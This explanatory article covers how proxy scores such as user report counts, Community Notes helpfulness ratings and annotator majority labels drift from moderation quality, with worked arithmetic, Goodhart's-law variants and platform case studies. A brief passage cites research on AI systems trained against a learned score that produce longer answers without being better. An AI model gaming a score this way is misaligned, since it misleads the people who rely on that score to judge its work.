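# Proxy scores in content moderation and crowd fact-checking: user reports, peer agreement and what happens when they are optimised

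## What a proxy score is and how it comes apart from quality

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts a platform removes, labels or leaves alone. Crowd fact-checking hands part of that work to volunteers, who write corrections to misleading posts and vote on one another's corrections. The target of each system is the quality it exists to deliver, which is justified removals for moderation and true corrections for fact-checking. Nobody can observe the target directly across large numbers of posts, so the people who run these systems count things like how many users reported a post or how many volunteers approved a correction. A number that stands in for the target is called a proxy score. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy score tends to stop tracking the target once people or systems select for higher scores or act to raise them.

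### Nine reports and no review

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings with the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The post drew more than 700,000 views, and several commenters pointed out that the video was fake. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described the case in its 2026 ruling *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*. Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems never ranked it high enough for a human to review. On the day of posting, a classifier (a program trained to spot likely misinformation) also put the video in a queue for outside fact-checkers, who never got to it.

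The target in this case is for people who see a fabricated war video to be able to tell that it is fabricated. The Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have attached its "High Risk AI" label. Meta had a count of user reports and a classifier's output to go on, and the count did not reliably show even what the reporters thought. The user who took the case to the Board complained that Meta allows "terrorism acts" and gave no clear sign of knowing that the video was fake. So at least one of the nine reports was probably about something other than fabrication.

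A similar video posted from the United States could have gone through Community Notes instead. Twitter, now X, launched that system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its American fact-checkers with a version built on X's open-source algorithm. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an advisory opinion from 2026, describes the steps. A volunteer writes a short note under the post and must link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note "helpful" or "not helpful" and pick a reason from a list. The algorithm then calculates a helpfulness score, which is high only if enough raters whose past ratings usually differ agree that the note is helpful. Ranking by this kind of support instead of by total votes is called bridging. If the score passes a threshold and the note breaks none of Meta's rules, the note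 appears under the post. X calls a published note "Currently Rated Helpful". Only about 8.3% of notes on X were published between January 2021 and January 2025, and Meta reported a rate of about 6% in September 2025.

So what happened to the fake video would still have depended on a score, just a different one. Raters can find a note helpful because it is true, but also because it is clear or polite, or because it embarrasses someone both camps dislike.

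### Why platforms steer by proxies

The most obvious reason to use a proxy score is volume. Meta flags more potential misinformation than its fact-checkers can review, so it needs a way to choose what they see first. Speed also matters. When Meta's policy staff finally examined the Haifa video, they concluded that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. Expert judgement is also expensive, and the Oversight Board cites media reports that Meta renewed its fact-checking contracts outside the United States for 2026 with less money.

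People disagree about what notes should achieve. Meta's page on its request for the Board's advice, *Community Notes PAO*, describes notes as a way to "add more context" to public posts, which is a looser aim than correcting false ones. Meta also allows notes on opinions and on politicians' posts, which its fact-checkers had to leave alone. The results seem to reflect this looser aim. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, looked at the first nationwide American vote since the change and found that notes appeared on politicians' posts but didn't always check facts. Whether a note that only adds context counts as a success depends on the target, and a platform that scores notes by helpfulness doesn't have to choose one.

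Platforms use these scores to rank work, reward contributors and judge whole systems. Report counts help to order a review queue, and on Meta a note with a higher helpfulness score may appear more prominently in the feed where volunteers look for notes to rate. On X, volunteers earn points for ratings that prove helpful, and need those points before they can write notes of their own. A company may cite the number of posts it removed or the share of notes it published as a measure of its whole system. A ranking error may only cause a delay, but a reward gives thousands of people a reason to try to raise the number, and a public benchmark gives the company a reason to do so too.

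### Precision, recall and prevalence

Precision and recall measure how well a system's decisions match its target. Precision is the share of items the system acted on that deserved the action, and recall is the share of items deserving action that it acted on. If 50 of 1,000 posts break the rules and a platform removes 40 posts, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Either figure alone can be high even when the system works badly. A platform that removes only one post, an obvious scam, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 2%. If it removes all 1,000 posts, its recall is 100% but its precision is 5%.

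Prevalence is the share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content, and a platform estimates it from a random sample of views. Suppose the 1,000 posts draw 100,000 views, 500 of them on posts that break the rules. Prevalence is then 0.5%, and a random sample of 2,000 views should contain about ten bad ones. If one of the 20 posts that the platform missed then gets another 5,000 views, prevalence rises to about 5.2%, while precision and recall do not change.

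For Community Notes, precision is the share of published notes that are correct, and recall is the share of misleading posts that get a note. Recall can be very low. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a count by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation. NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false claims about the 2026 midterms that it examined on X carried no note and only 13 posts had one, which puts recall at about 7%. This estimate depends on the accuracy of NewsGuard's list of falsehoods, and every figure of this kind likewise depends on somebody establishing which items deserved action. That requires an audit, an independent check of a sample by people whose judgement does not enter the score.

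### Goodhart's law and its four routes

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the original remark in a paper for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. The subject was monetary targeting, the then new practice of steering an economy by the growth of its money supply. Goodhart warned that a pattern seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody leans on it to control the economy. He has called this a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. (Its "target" is the number people chase, in other words the proxy score.)

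The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a harsher and arguably earlier version of this argument. He argued that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort whatever it monitors. His example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, shows both kinds of damage. A department under pressure could corrupt the statistic by not recording complaints until it had solved them. The pressure could also distort policing itself, because a burglar could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved break-ins, probably including some that other people had committed.

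"Goodhart's law" now refers to several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional (selection on noise), extremal (extreme values), causal (broken causal links) and adversarial (deliberate gaming). The distinction is useful because the remedies differ.

Selection on noise needs no bad behaviour from anyone. Every score contains some error, and whoever picks the highest scores picks lucky errors along with good items. Manheim and Garrabrant write the score as the true goal plus random noise. Put a note on a scale of that kind, and suppose that quality and error are independent, that both average zero, and that both follow the same bell curve with equal variance. The note scores 3. How good is it? Nothing statistical tells the two parts apart, so on average each supplies half of the total, and the note's expected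 quality is 1.5. The general rule for bell curves centred on zero is:

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

A platform that knows how noisy its scores are can correct for this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed systems, treats selection on noise as the easiest form of proxy failure to correct. It recommends Bayes' rule, which in practice means pulling each score towards the average, and noisier scores further. This can change the order of the items, but only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the average quality is 0. A note that scores 3 on a handful of ratings, with error variance three times the variance of quality, has an expected quality of 0.75. A note that scores 2 on hundreds of ratings, with error variance a quarter of the variance of quality, has an expected quality of 1.6 and should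 rank higher.

Failures at extreme values are harder to predict. A score may track quality well across its ordinary range but not at the top, where people had little data when they adopted it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limits. In moderation, a post with ten reports may well be worse than a post with two. But a post with fifty thousand reports has probably been seen by an enormous number of people, and the count may mostly reflect how famous the poster is.

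How much damage this does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model of goal plus error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the damage is very weak. Under a power law, huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors follow a power law and have a thicker tail than the goal, the correlation between score and goal turns negative among the top scores, so a higher score there tends to mean a worse result. Report counts plausibly have errors of this kind, since a few posts attract a vast number of reports. An average of votes between "not helpful" and "helpful" has a ceiling, so its errors cannot be as large.

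A proxy can also fail through a broken causal link. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained against a learned score, gives an example: longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to run long, yet selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Source links might be the equivalent in moderation. Suppose a platform notices that notes with three links are more accurate than notes with one, because careful writers cite more, so it requires three links. Careless writers add two more, accuracy doesn't improve, and the platform can no longer use the number of links to identify careful writers. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of failure by the fact that the organisation's own intervention destroys the relationship it relied on.

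People sometimes game a proxy score deliberately to serve their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly legendary) story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Other examples are report campaigns against a disliked account, raters who coordinate their votes, and part of the Haifa case. When the Oversight Board asked who ran the page, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, one of them for engagement abuse, which means using deceptive practices to inflate a post's engagement. Engagement is also a proxy score, for what people find worth watching, and the page had been eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars programme. Meta's investigation of the people gaming engagement led to the video's removal, after nine reports had failed to do so.

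### When contributors can raise the error alone

Gaming can increase the share of notes that get published while lowering their average quality. Suppose that, in the example of the note that scored 3, quality and error each have a variance of 1, and the platform publishes every note that scores above 3. Without gaming, about 1.7% of notes pass, and their average quality is about 1.75. If every writer then learns a trick that adds 2 points without improving accuracy, perhaps a tone that raters like, about 24% of notes pass. Anyone who judges the programme by its output will see this fourteenfold increase as an improvement, but the average quality of published notes falls to about 0.92, and a note that scores exactly 3 has an expected quality of 0.5.

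If every writer adds the same 2 points, the ranking doesn't change, and the platform can undo the damage by raising its threshold from 3 to 5. Moving the threshold can't fix uneven gaming. When only some writers use the trick, a gamed note of average quality beats an honest note of quality 1.5 that had the same luck. Writers with weak notes also have the most to gain from gaming. If each writer adds exactly as many points as the note falls short of some common standard, the score no longer reflects quality, only luck. If the writers of the weakest notes add even more than that, high scores will indicate bad notes.

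### When raising the score still pays

Optimising a proxy can still be worth doing. If scores differ from quality only through random noise, a note that scores 3 is expected to be better than one that scores 2, even though both are expected to be worse than their scores. A platform needs to know whether the other ways a score can diverge from quality are ruled out or sufficiently limited.

A proxy score tracks quality better when whatever raises the score also raises quality. If looking for a source makes writers catch their own mistakes, rewarding sources improves notes, whatever the writers' motives. It also tracks quality better when it is hard to game. Meta requires contributors to have an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, and it admits them from a waitlist gradually and at random. Each measure makes it harder to add fake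 raters, but the Oversight Board could not tell from the information Meta supplied whether the safeguards match the threat.

The last condition is mild pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant note that where causal links can break, an extreme intervention may achieve less than a moderate one. *Embedded Agency* similarly describes typical outcomes as staying within the range where the proxy works, and optimising too hard as pushing outcomes beyond it. Pressure also depends on what people stand to gain. Campbell compared Chicago's vote count, which had elaborate safeguards against fraud, with its census, which had few. People trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while almost nothing had depended on the census until recently.

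## User reports as a measure of harm

A user report takes a few taps to send and can make someone else lose a post or an account. People can therefore easily inflate the number of reports, and they often have a reason to. Platforms still rely on reports because users notice abuse that automatic detection misses. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* that reports are the main way platforms learn of abuse in encrypted chats and other places moderators cannot see.

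Bluesky, a social network with about 41 million users, received 9.97 million user reports in 2025, according to its *2025 Transparency Report* (2026). The reports came from 1.24 million people, about 3% of its users.

### What happens to a report

A post is reported only if someone sees it and objects, so a hateful post in a group where everybody agrees with it may attract no reports. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged posts. They found that people flag partly because they expect others to do the same, which would keep the platform clean for everyone. The interviewees also had large gaps in their understanding of how platforms judge flags.

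The user next chooses a reason from a list, and the design of the list affects how many reports each category receives. In 2025 Bluesky replaced its 6 broad reasons with 39 specific ones. One new option, for adult content without a label, received 83,270 reports in the six weeks after its introduction in November. Bluesky also expects reports in its "other" category to fall as people get used to the new menu, even if the amount of harm stays the same.

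The reason a user chooses determines which team gets the report, and moderators then consider the report alongside others about the same account. Nearly 73% of the accounts that Bluesky users reported in 2025 received more than one report. A moderator has to work out whether these reports describe several offences or one unpopular post.

The platform also has to decide which reports to review first. Bluesky ranks them by severity and by patterns of behaviour, and repeat reports of one post do not speed up its review. Twitter combined reports with algorithms to detect violations, as Jiménez-Durán (2021) describes in *The Economics of Content Moderation*. At Meta, nine reports may not be enough to get a post to a reviewer, as the Haifa video showed.

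A moderator or a program then decides what to do. Until August 2024, Bluesky's moderators dealt with most reports within 40 minutes, according to *Bluesky 2024 Moderation Report* (Rodericks, 2025). A wave of new users from Brazil then pushed the volume as high as 50,000 reports a day and created a backlog. In December, Bluesky began to process some kinds of report automatically, such as those about impersonation. This cut the wait to seconds in the clearest cases but also caused some false positives, or actions against people who had broken no rule. Signal, an encrypted messenger, uses a milder automatic response: after several reports about an account, its software asks the account holder to prove that they are human.

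Each moderation decision can affect later ones. Since November 2025 Bluesky has recorded violations as strikes, and an account with more strikes gets longer suspensions and eventually a permanent ban, so a wrongful strike makes the next penalty heavier. Platforms also use past reports and decisions to train classifiers, whose output can move a later post up the review queue.

### Why most reported posts can be harmless

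When rule-breaking is rare, even fairly careful users fill the queue with harmless posts. Suppose that 1% of posts break a rule, and that users report 20% of those posts and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 posts, 100 break the rule, and users report 20 of them. They also report 99 of the 9,900 harmless posts. So only 20 of the 119 reported posts, about 17%, break the rule, although a bad post is twenty times as likely as a harmless one to draw a report. The general formula is:

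share of reported posts that break the rule = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all posts that break the rule, r is the share of those posts that users report, and f is the share of harmless posts that users report.

Now suppose that a campaign doubles the number of harmless posts that users report, from 99 to 198. The share of reported posts that break the rule falls to 20 out of 218, or about 9%. Users still report the same 20 bad posts, but moderators who have time to review only 119 posts, in random order, would now reach about 11 of them instead of all 20. A campaign against one group can therefore weaken protection for everybody else.

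The answer also depends on how strictly the platform defines a violation. Jiménez-Durán had three paid annotators label each of about 10,000 random tweets from August 2020. Hate speech made up 0.56% of tweets if two annotators had to agree, and 0.11% if all three did. At the reporting rates in the example, about 10% of reported tweets would be hateful under the looser definition and about 2% under the stricter one.

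Reports are still useful at these rates. In the original example, a moderator who opened posts at random would find one violation in a hundred, compared with 17 in a hundred among reported posts. Reports are therefore a good way to choose which posts to review, but removing every reported post would lead to about five wrongful removals for every correct one.

### What people report as false news

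Platforms rarely let researchers see real user reports. One exception is *Listen to What They Say* (Etienne and Çelebi, 2023), a study in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* of reports of "false news" on Facebook and Instagram. Both authors worked at Meta and declared the conflict of interest. They started with 97.4 million reports that users in France, Britain and the United States filed between 3 June and 3 July 2020. About 85% came from Instagram in the United States, where the average reported item had received roughly 500 reports.

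Etienne and Çelebi labelled 8,975 items by hand, about 1,500 for each platform in each country. If a post contained a claim that somebody could reasonably dispute, they assumed that the user had reported it for that claim. Even with this generous assumption, fact-checkers had confirmed only 7% of the items as false.

| What the reported item contained | Share of sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
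| A claim that fact-checkers had confirmed as false | 7% | Accurate report |
| Another disputable claim | 35% | Sincere report, but of something unconfirmed or unimportant |
| A confirmed or likely breach of another rule, such as spam or violence | 20% | Wrong category |
| Unclear cases | 3% | Unknown |
| An opinion, a joke or no claim at all | 34% | Probably dislike or spite |

Because Etienne and Çelebi balanced the sample across countries and avoided duplicates, these shares do not describe all 97.4 million reports.

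People in the sample seem to use the "false news" report in four ways. Some report claims they believe to be false, as the button intends. Others use it to annoy the poster, and many of the irrelevant items were photos of happy couples or selfies at the gym. Others report real violations under the wrong heading, which is surprising on Instagram because "false news" came last in a list of eight reasons and the others fitted better. Finally, some people seem to want moderators to look into an accusation, such as a post that calls a waiter racist. When the accuser had asked readers to report the accused person, readers often reported the accuser's post instead.

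Etienne and Çelebi attribute at least 55% of the inaccuracy to confusion about the rules and the reporting menu. They add the 35% and the 20% in the table, but these are shares of all the items. As a share of the inaccurate items, the total is about 59%. They also give users the benefit of the doubt, since nobody can tell whether a person who reported a disputable claim thought it false or merely disliked it. The estimate is still good evidence against treating every failed report as abuse.

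Instagram items with disputable claims tended to attract more reports than irrelevant ones, but below about 20,000 reports the count did not separate disputable claims well from opinions and jokes. The count also did not distinguish items that broke other rules from irrelevant ones. The four most-reported items had more than 329,279 reports each. One contained a disputable claim, one was an opinion or a joke, one belonged under another heading and one was irrelevant. Four items are too few to prove much, but they fit the earlier argument that extreme report counts may have little to do with quality.

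Combining several kinds of report worked better. Etienne and Çelebi trained a small classifier using only the number of reports that each Instagram item had received under ten headings, including "spam", "hate speech" and "I don't like it". Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.56 for disputable claims and 0.63 for items filed under the wrong heading. Scores were higher within single countries, at 0.84 for wrongly filed items in France, where spam was the main problem, and 0.72 in the United States, where misinformation was. These national scores are uncertain because the test set held only about 450 items across three countries. The results suggest that a platform can use the pattern of reports to send a post to the right team, but not to decide whether it is false.

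### How much one report changes

A report also affects the outcome that a platform may later use to judge that report. Jiménez-Durán measured this effect in a field experiment on Twitter in July and August 2020. Of the 6,148 tweets in the sample, 98% contained a slur about disability and the rest contained a Holocaust-denial term. Jiménez-Durán used 11 accounts to report a random half of the tweets for hateful conduct and left the other half unreported.

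Within three weeks, Twitter had removed 2.1% of the unreported tweets and 3.5% of the reported ones, so a report made removal 66% more likely. Most of the effect came in the first four days. The reported tweets were chosen at random, so the two halves should have been equally hateful on average, but anyone measuring hate by counting removals would have judged the reported half much worse.

The effect was small in absolute terms, as 96.5% of the reported tweets stayed up. Not all of these were missed violations, since only 30% of the sample was labelled hate speech by a majority of annotators. Reporting the tweets also had no significant effect on how much the people who posted them tweeted or how hateful their later tweets were. But people the tweets had attacked spent about 13% more time posting and liking on Twitter over the next three weeks, so reporting may help targets of abuse even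 when it does not change the abusers' behaviour.

### Who reports

If a few people send most of the reports, the count reflects what those people notice and object to. Quint and colleagues (2026), in *Bystanders and Reporters*, surveyed 699 people who had used REspect!, a German organisation that accepts reports of possibly illegal posts. REspect! is a "Trusted Flagger" under the European Union's Digital Services Act, so platforms must give its reports priority. The researchers compared these users with a sample of 1,353 people chosen to resemble the German population.

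The reporters were well educated. They were far more politically active than the general sample, much further to the left, and more willing to limit speech to prevent harm. In the previous year, 84% had signed a petition and half had been to a protest. When asked why they report in general, 35% named civic duty and 19% named advocacy for a particular cause. Only 18% had reported an attack on themselves, while 39% had reported attacks on groups they did not belong to.

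These people are not typical of everyone who presses a report button. About 34% of Germans say they have reported something to a platform, but only about 5% have used an outside organisation. The survey was also voluntary, so it probably attracted the most committed people. The two groups answered slightly different questions about ideology, but the gap between their answers was so wide that the wording is unlikely to explain all of it. The evidence is strong enough to doubt that reports represent the views of the whole community. It doesn't show that the reports were wrong, because activists may recognise illegal threats more often than other people do.

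### Mass reporting

Mass reporting is an attempt to get someone's posts removed or account banned by sending many reports at once. In 2021 the *Los Angeles Times* article *Inside TikTok's mass reporting problem* described a script, signed "H4xton", that sent a surge of reports to TikTok's moderators. Some campaigns are political. Etienne and Çelebi cite research by the Stanford Internet Observatory on a network of accounts in Pakistan that used mass reporting to silence critics.

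People who earn their living on a platform can lose income as well as posts when they are attacked with malicious reports. In *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed creators who had experienced such attacks. They described takedowns and bans with few places to turn for help, and the penalties could restrict their access to the platform's support. Carolina Are's *Malicious flagging* links the practice to the loss of accounts among marginalised communities, journalists and activists.

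A reporting campaign can succeed even when moderators are nearly always right, because reports take almost no effort to file and the attacker needs only a few mistakes. Suppose moderators wrongly remove 1% of the harmless posts they review. An attacker who reports 200 harmless posts by the same creator can expect two wrongful removals, and the chance of at least one is about 87%. If the platform counts strikes, those two removals may be enough for a suspension.

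New rules are particularly easy to exploit because moderators have little practice applying them. In December 2021 Twitter admitted that it had wrongly suspended accounts under a policy it had just introduced. Techdirt's *Twitter Admits It Messed Up Suspending Accounts Under New Policy* (2021) argued that every company with such rules needs to plan for abuse of the moderation process as well as for abusive posts.

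### What the defences cost

One defence, which Etienne and Çelebi recommend, is to give more weight to people whose past reports were accurate. In their data, one Instagram user had reported 37 different items, ten of which were in the labelled sample. Fact-checkers had confirmed eight of those ten as misinformation, compared with 7% of the whole sample. But the same user had sent 1,175 reports in 90 days. A plain count of reports would count this person an average of about 32 times per item, so a platform should count reporters instead, even when they are honest.

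Weighting puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Somebody who reports a threat for the first time has no record but may be the only witness. The record also depends on the platform's own decisions. If moderators regularly fail to recognise abuse in a minority language, the people who report it will look unreliable, and the platform will give their reports even less weight. An attacker can build up a good record by reporting obvious spam and then use it against an opponent. If committed reporters resemble those Quint and colleagues surveyed, weighting gives a small and politically unusual group even more influence.

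A platform can also require reports from people with no connection to one another before it acts on a post. If two separate groups of users each report posts at the rates in the earlier example, and their reports are independent, the reports will overlap on 4 of the 100 bad posts and about 1 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 80% of the posts that both groups report therefore break the rules, compared with 17% for one group alone. But the platform catches only 4% of violations instead of 20%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because some harmless posts annoy people in both groups. The requirement is useless for a private message with a single recipient, and attackers can defeat it by recruiting people who appear unconnected.

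Penalties for false reports would make attacks riskier for the attackers. Bluesky forbids coordinated reporting that aims to silence permissible speech, but treats many independent reports of a post as a sign of real concern. The two are hard to tell apart, because an angry community and an organised campaign can produce the same surge of reports. Penalising every unsuccessful report would be worse. In Etienne and Çelebi's sample, it would have affected more people who were probably sincere (55% of items) than people who were probably not (34%). It would also discourage victims from reporting, and Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 47% of people who have experienced harassment already do not report the harasser.

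### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to rely more on user reports. It would still search automatically for illegal content and severe violations, but for less severe ones it would more often wait for somebody to report a post. Meta presented this as a way to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong. Meta made an exception for teenagers and continued to hide bullying from them automatically, which suggests that it expected some harm to get through while it waited for reports.

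Meta halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported worldwide precision of over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025. By mid-2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

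A company can reduce wrongful removals by judging posts better or by removing fewer of them. At a precision of 85%, removing 1,000 posts results in 150 wrongful removals, while removing 500 results in 75. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that more enforcement likewise means more wrongful removals, even when precision is stable. The digital rights group SMEX argued that Meta's numbers improved partly because the company was looking for fewer violations.

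Meta's removals seem to have become both more precise and less frequent. Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required more certainty before a removal and sometimes added extra layers of review, all of which should improve precision. It also acted on less content in many policy areas. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so the later global figures are a modest improvement, or hardly any if the true figure was near the top of that range. The comparison is rough because the December estimate excluded large spam attacks, but a change of this size could not by itself cut mistakes by three quarters. If precision in the United States rose from 85% to 90%, for example, removals would also have had to fall by more than 60%.

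Prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, is a better measure of what the change let through. It stayed about the same in most policy areas. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose much more.

| Period | Share of Facebook views going to violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change |
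|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | Rose again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

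The share roughly tripled in eighteen months, but weaker enforcement may not explain the whole increase because the labelling also changed, and a stricter reviewer finds more violations in the same sample. Still, Meta named its effort to reduce mistakes as a cause in the first half of 2025, so the harm was real, though initially small in absolute terms, at two or three extra views in every 10,000. The figure eventually fell because automatic detection improved, and Meta gave a similar reason for a fall in nudity on Facebook in 2026. These reports contain no evidence that user reports made up for the automatic searches that Meta gave up.

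### When reports or removals fall

After the change, a smaller share of the content Meta acted on was found before a user reported it. When Meta removes a post only after a user reports it, somebody who objects to the post has already seen it. Waiting for reports can therefore lead to fewer removals and more harm at the same time. But removals also fall when people post less that breaks the rules, so a drop in removals could have either cause.

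Falling reports are just as ambiguous. In October 2025 Bluesky began detecting toxic replies and hiding them behind an extra click, unless they came from accounts the viewer followed. Daily reports of anti-social behaviour dropped by about 79%, and Bluesky took this as evidence that people were encountering much less toxicity. That is plausible, and less exposure means less harm. But hiding replies reduces reports whether or not the replies are toxic, because people rarely report what they don't see. The drop is therefore not evidence that Bluesky hid the right replies or that people wrote fewer toxic ones.

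Reports per 1,000 active users on Bluesky fell by 51% over 2025. Part of the fall was due to moderation. The year began with a large backlog, and posts waiting for review may have collected several reports each. A platform that reviews posts faster can therefore receive fewer reports even if what people post doesn't change.

The number of reports also falls when people give up on reporting. A policy specialist says in *Shouting into the Void*, a report by the writers' organisation PEN America republished by IFEX, that people who constantly feel they are wasting their time will stop reporting. Some take their complaints elsewhere. The main reason people gave Quint and colleagues for using REspect! was that platforms failed to act on what they reported. If these people stop using the platform's own form, the platform's count of reports falls while the abuse continues.

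A platform can check a fall in reports against prevalence, because a random sample of views does not depend on anyone's willingness to complain. If both fall, harm has probably declined, but if only reports fall, the platform is probably detecting less. However, prevalence counts views, so a threat that only its target reads barely affects it, however frightening the threat is, and the target's report may be the only sign that anything happened.

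## Training automatic moderators on human labels and past removals

A classifier learns from examples that people have judged. A platform can pay annotators to label comments or reuse old moderation decisions, including those that began with a user report. Developers score the classifier by how often it gives the same answer as those people. This agreement is therefore a proxy score for being right, and training directly aims to raise it.

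### How a majority becomes the right answer

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe the usual procedure in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. Several people label each comment, and the developers keep a single answer, often the majority's. They train a model to predict that answer, then test it on labelled comments held back from training. If three out of five annotators call a comment toxic, the developers record it as toxic, just as they would if all five had. If the model classifies the comment as harmless, that counts as an error, even though two of the five annotators would agree with it.

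This works well for asking whether a photo contains a cat, since almost everyone agrees and the few who don't have probably made a mistake. It is harder for harassment and hate speech. Gordon and colleagues cite one study in which moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts, and another in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. In a third, annotators of 24,000 tweets agreed 92% of the time. But a majority saw hate speech in only 5% of the tweets, and the annotators were unanimous that it was present in only 1.3%, so despite the high overall agreement, they disagreed about most of the tweets that might be hate speech.

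### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Suppose two moderators each remove 10% of posts and agree on 90% of posts. If each removed posts at random at that rate, both would remove a given post 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would keep it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance alone gives 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

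If two moderators each remove 100 of 1,000 posts and disagree on 100, they agree on 90% of posts. Both remove the same 50, and each removes another 50 alone, so they agree on removing only a third of the 150 posts that at least one of them removes. A moderator who never removed anything would also agree with either of them on 90% of posts, but with a kappa of 0.

Kappa can mislead too when one answer is very common, a problem that *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) traces to Feinstein and Cicchetti. If two moderators each remove 1% of posts but never the same ones, they agree on 98% of posts, yet their kappa is about −0.01. In a medical study, *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure, but kappa was −0.01 because nearly every conversation deserved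 the top score and a few differences determined the result. A low kappa may mean that moderators are unreliable, or only that they had very few violations to agree on. A high kappa shows that moderators are consistent, but they can be consistent because they share a prejudice.

### What the majority label hides

Gordon and colleagues wanted to know what share of people would agree with each of a model's decisions, so they first had to separate real disagreement from carelessness. They used 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, each labelled by at least four people. Some annotators had labelled the same comment twice, and they contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments that split people about 60 to 40.

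If a person departs from their usual view with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A rate of 29% implies that p is about 0.176. Now take a comment that six out of ten annotators call toxic, and let T be the share of people whose usual view is "toxic". Then:

0.6 = T × 0.824 + (1 − T) × 0.176

This gives a T of about 0.65. Correcting for slips makes the majority slightly larger, but about a third of people still disagree with it.

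Gordon and colleagues then compared a real toxicity model with an imaginary perfect one that always predicts the majority label. One of their measures, ROC AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | What its answers are compared with | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
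| Perfect | Individual people's usual views | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Real | Majority labels | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Real | Individual people's usual views | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

When scored against individual people's views, the real model had about the same ROC AUC as the perfect one. Predicting the majority label better would hardly have helped, because the remaining errors came from people disagreeing with one another.

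The exact figures are uncertain. A different way of estimating slips gave the perfect model an ROC AUC of 0.81. When Gordon and colleagues tested their method on comments that the same people had labelled at least three times, it corrected only about a third of the error in ROC AUC. But the tasks differ greatly. After the correction, a perfect model would score 99.7% on choosing the right meaning of a word, 91% on recognising objects in images and 63% on judging whether articles are credible.

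*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found a similar gap with Jigsaw's Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. Only half of the participants agreed with it about comments it rated 90% likely to be toxic. Choosing a separate threshold for each person raised accuracy by 86%. Personal thresholds could work for hiding comments in someone's own feed, but when a platform removes a comment, the decision applies to everyone.

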